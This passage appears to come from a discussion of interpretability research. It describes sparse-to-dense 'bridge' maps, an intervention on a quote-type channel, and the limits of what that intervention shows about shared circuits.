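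Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", linear maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. The training rewarded correct predictions from runs that started in one model and crossed a bridge to finish in the other. To test the bridges, they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

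This shows that the dense model stores the quote type in a form the bridge can reach. It doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses the quote type through the same circuit, because any model that stores it along one direction could respond this way. The mistakes on long lists are better evidence of a shared mechanism, although other ways of counting brackets might also fail there.
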